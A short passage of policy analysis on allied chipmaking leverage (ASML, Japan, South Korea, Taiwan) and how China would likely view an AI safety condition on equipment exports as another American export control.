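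They are very unlikely to use this leverage against the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally in NATO. ASML's machines also contain American technology, which gives the US government some control over where the company can sell them. The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, largely at American urging. An AI safety condition from the same countries would probably apply only to China, and the Chinese government would likely see it as another American export control.
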